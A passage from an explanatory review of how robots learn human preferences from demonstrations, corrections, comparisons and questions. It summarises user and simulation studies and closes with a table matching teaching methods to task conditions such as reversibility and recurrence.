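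Participants rated the unified method as a better learner than each of the other three (p < 0.05). On all three tasks, its behaviour was also significantly closer to what was intended than that of the adversarial and Atari methods, but it clearly beat imitation only at keeping away from the user. Participants did not find it significantly easier to teach, and they did not significantly prefer giving several kinds of feedback. They would rather use it again than the two slower methods, possibly because it saved them five minutes.

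The four robots differed both in how they learned and in the feedback people gave them, so the study does not show how much the mixture of feedback contributed. With five people per task, it could also have missed a moderate difference in ease. Switching between kinds of feedback may also take effort. Vats and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that difficult questions with frequent changes of context tire the teacher mentally.

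Mehta and Losey also compared their unified method with two that rely on features, using simulated people who gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robot had all the right features, the feature-based methods did as well or better. When a feature was missing, the unified method did as well or better, even though one of the other two received ten extra demonstrations to learn that feature. A designer who can list what users care about should therefore give the robot that list, and use the more flexible kind of learning for jobs where nobody can write one.

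Adding more kinds of feedback does not always help. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds in ten environments, including walking robots, driving and a robot arm. The simulated teacher gave ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, scored typical situations, and said which of two typical situations was better. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Scores for typical situations generally worked best, but the researchers acknowledge that these would be hard to collect from people.

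They then trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and averaged the predictions of all six. In one walking task, the average did as well as the best single model. In another, it was no better than the typical single model, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a few well-chosen kinds of feedback works better than combining all six. Each reward model learned from 10,000 pieces of simulated feedback, so the rankings may not apply to a robot that gets 20 answers from one tired person. But averaging could fail in the same way on any robot, because it gives the least reliable model as much weight as the best one.

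### Matching the method to the job

The table below gives rules of thumb based on this evidence. Nobody has tested them as a set, and for many jobs they will conflict. Whether a mistake can be undone should usually take priority, because saving ten minutes of teaching isn't worth destroying somebody's laptop. The number of times the task will recur comes next, since it determines how much teaching is worthwhile.

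The coffee robot can't undo a spill on a laptop, so it should settle its route and show the user its plan before it moves. The task recurs every day, which justifies several minutes of teaching. If the user can guide the arm comfortably, a good start is one demonstration followed by questions about whatever it left unclear. The user will be sitting at the table anyway, so they can correct harmless details, such as how high the arm carries the cup, while the arm moves. The stop button should stay within reach for faults and surprises, but the robot should not depend on it, because people pay less attention when nothing is happening.

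| The job | Favoured method | Main cost to the person | Sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person can perform the task well | One demonstration, then questions | Guiding or steering the arm | Answers keep contradicting the demonstration |
| The person cannot perform it well | Questions | Watching and comparing motions | Many ties, or different answers to a repeated question |
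| The robot can show outcomes beforehand | Questions, then approval of the plan | Watching before any work gets done | The person approves a motion on screen but stops it in the room |
| The robot cannot show them realistically | Slow, supervised runs with corrections | Staying close and paying attention | The person has to correct the same fault again and again |
| A mistake is reversible | Corrections or ratings during the work | Putting up with some bad behaviour | Corrections do not become rarer |
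| A mistake is not reversible | Questions and approval first, with a stop button as backup | More teaching before the first run, then watching | The person has to press the button to prevent harm |
| Someone is present anyway | Corrections | Interruptions to what they were doing | Corrections come late, or the person misses mistakes |
| Nobody would otherwise be present | Questions in batches, and requests for help | Answering at inconvenient times | The robot often stands idle waiting for a reply |
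| The features are known | Questions chosen by information gain | Typically 20 or more answers | The robot mispredicts answers it was sure of |
| The features are not known | A mixture of demonstrations, corrections and questions | More varied teaching | The robot does well in familiar scenes and badly in new ones |
| The task will recur often | Thorough teaching at the start | Effort before there is any benefit | The task or the preference changes before the teaching pays off |
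| The task will rarely recur | Leaving it to the person, or approving a single plan | Doing the task, or checking the plan | The same request keeps coming back |
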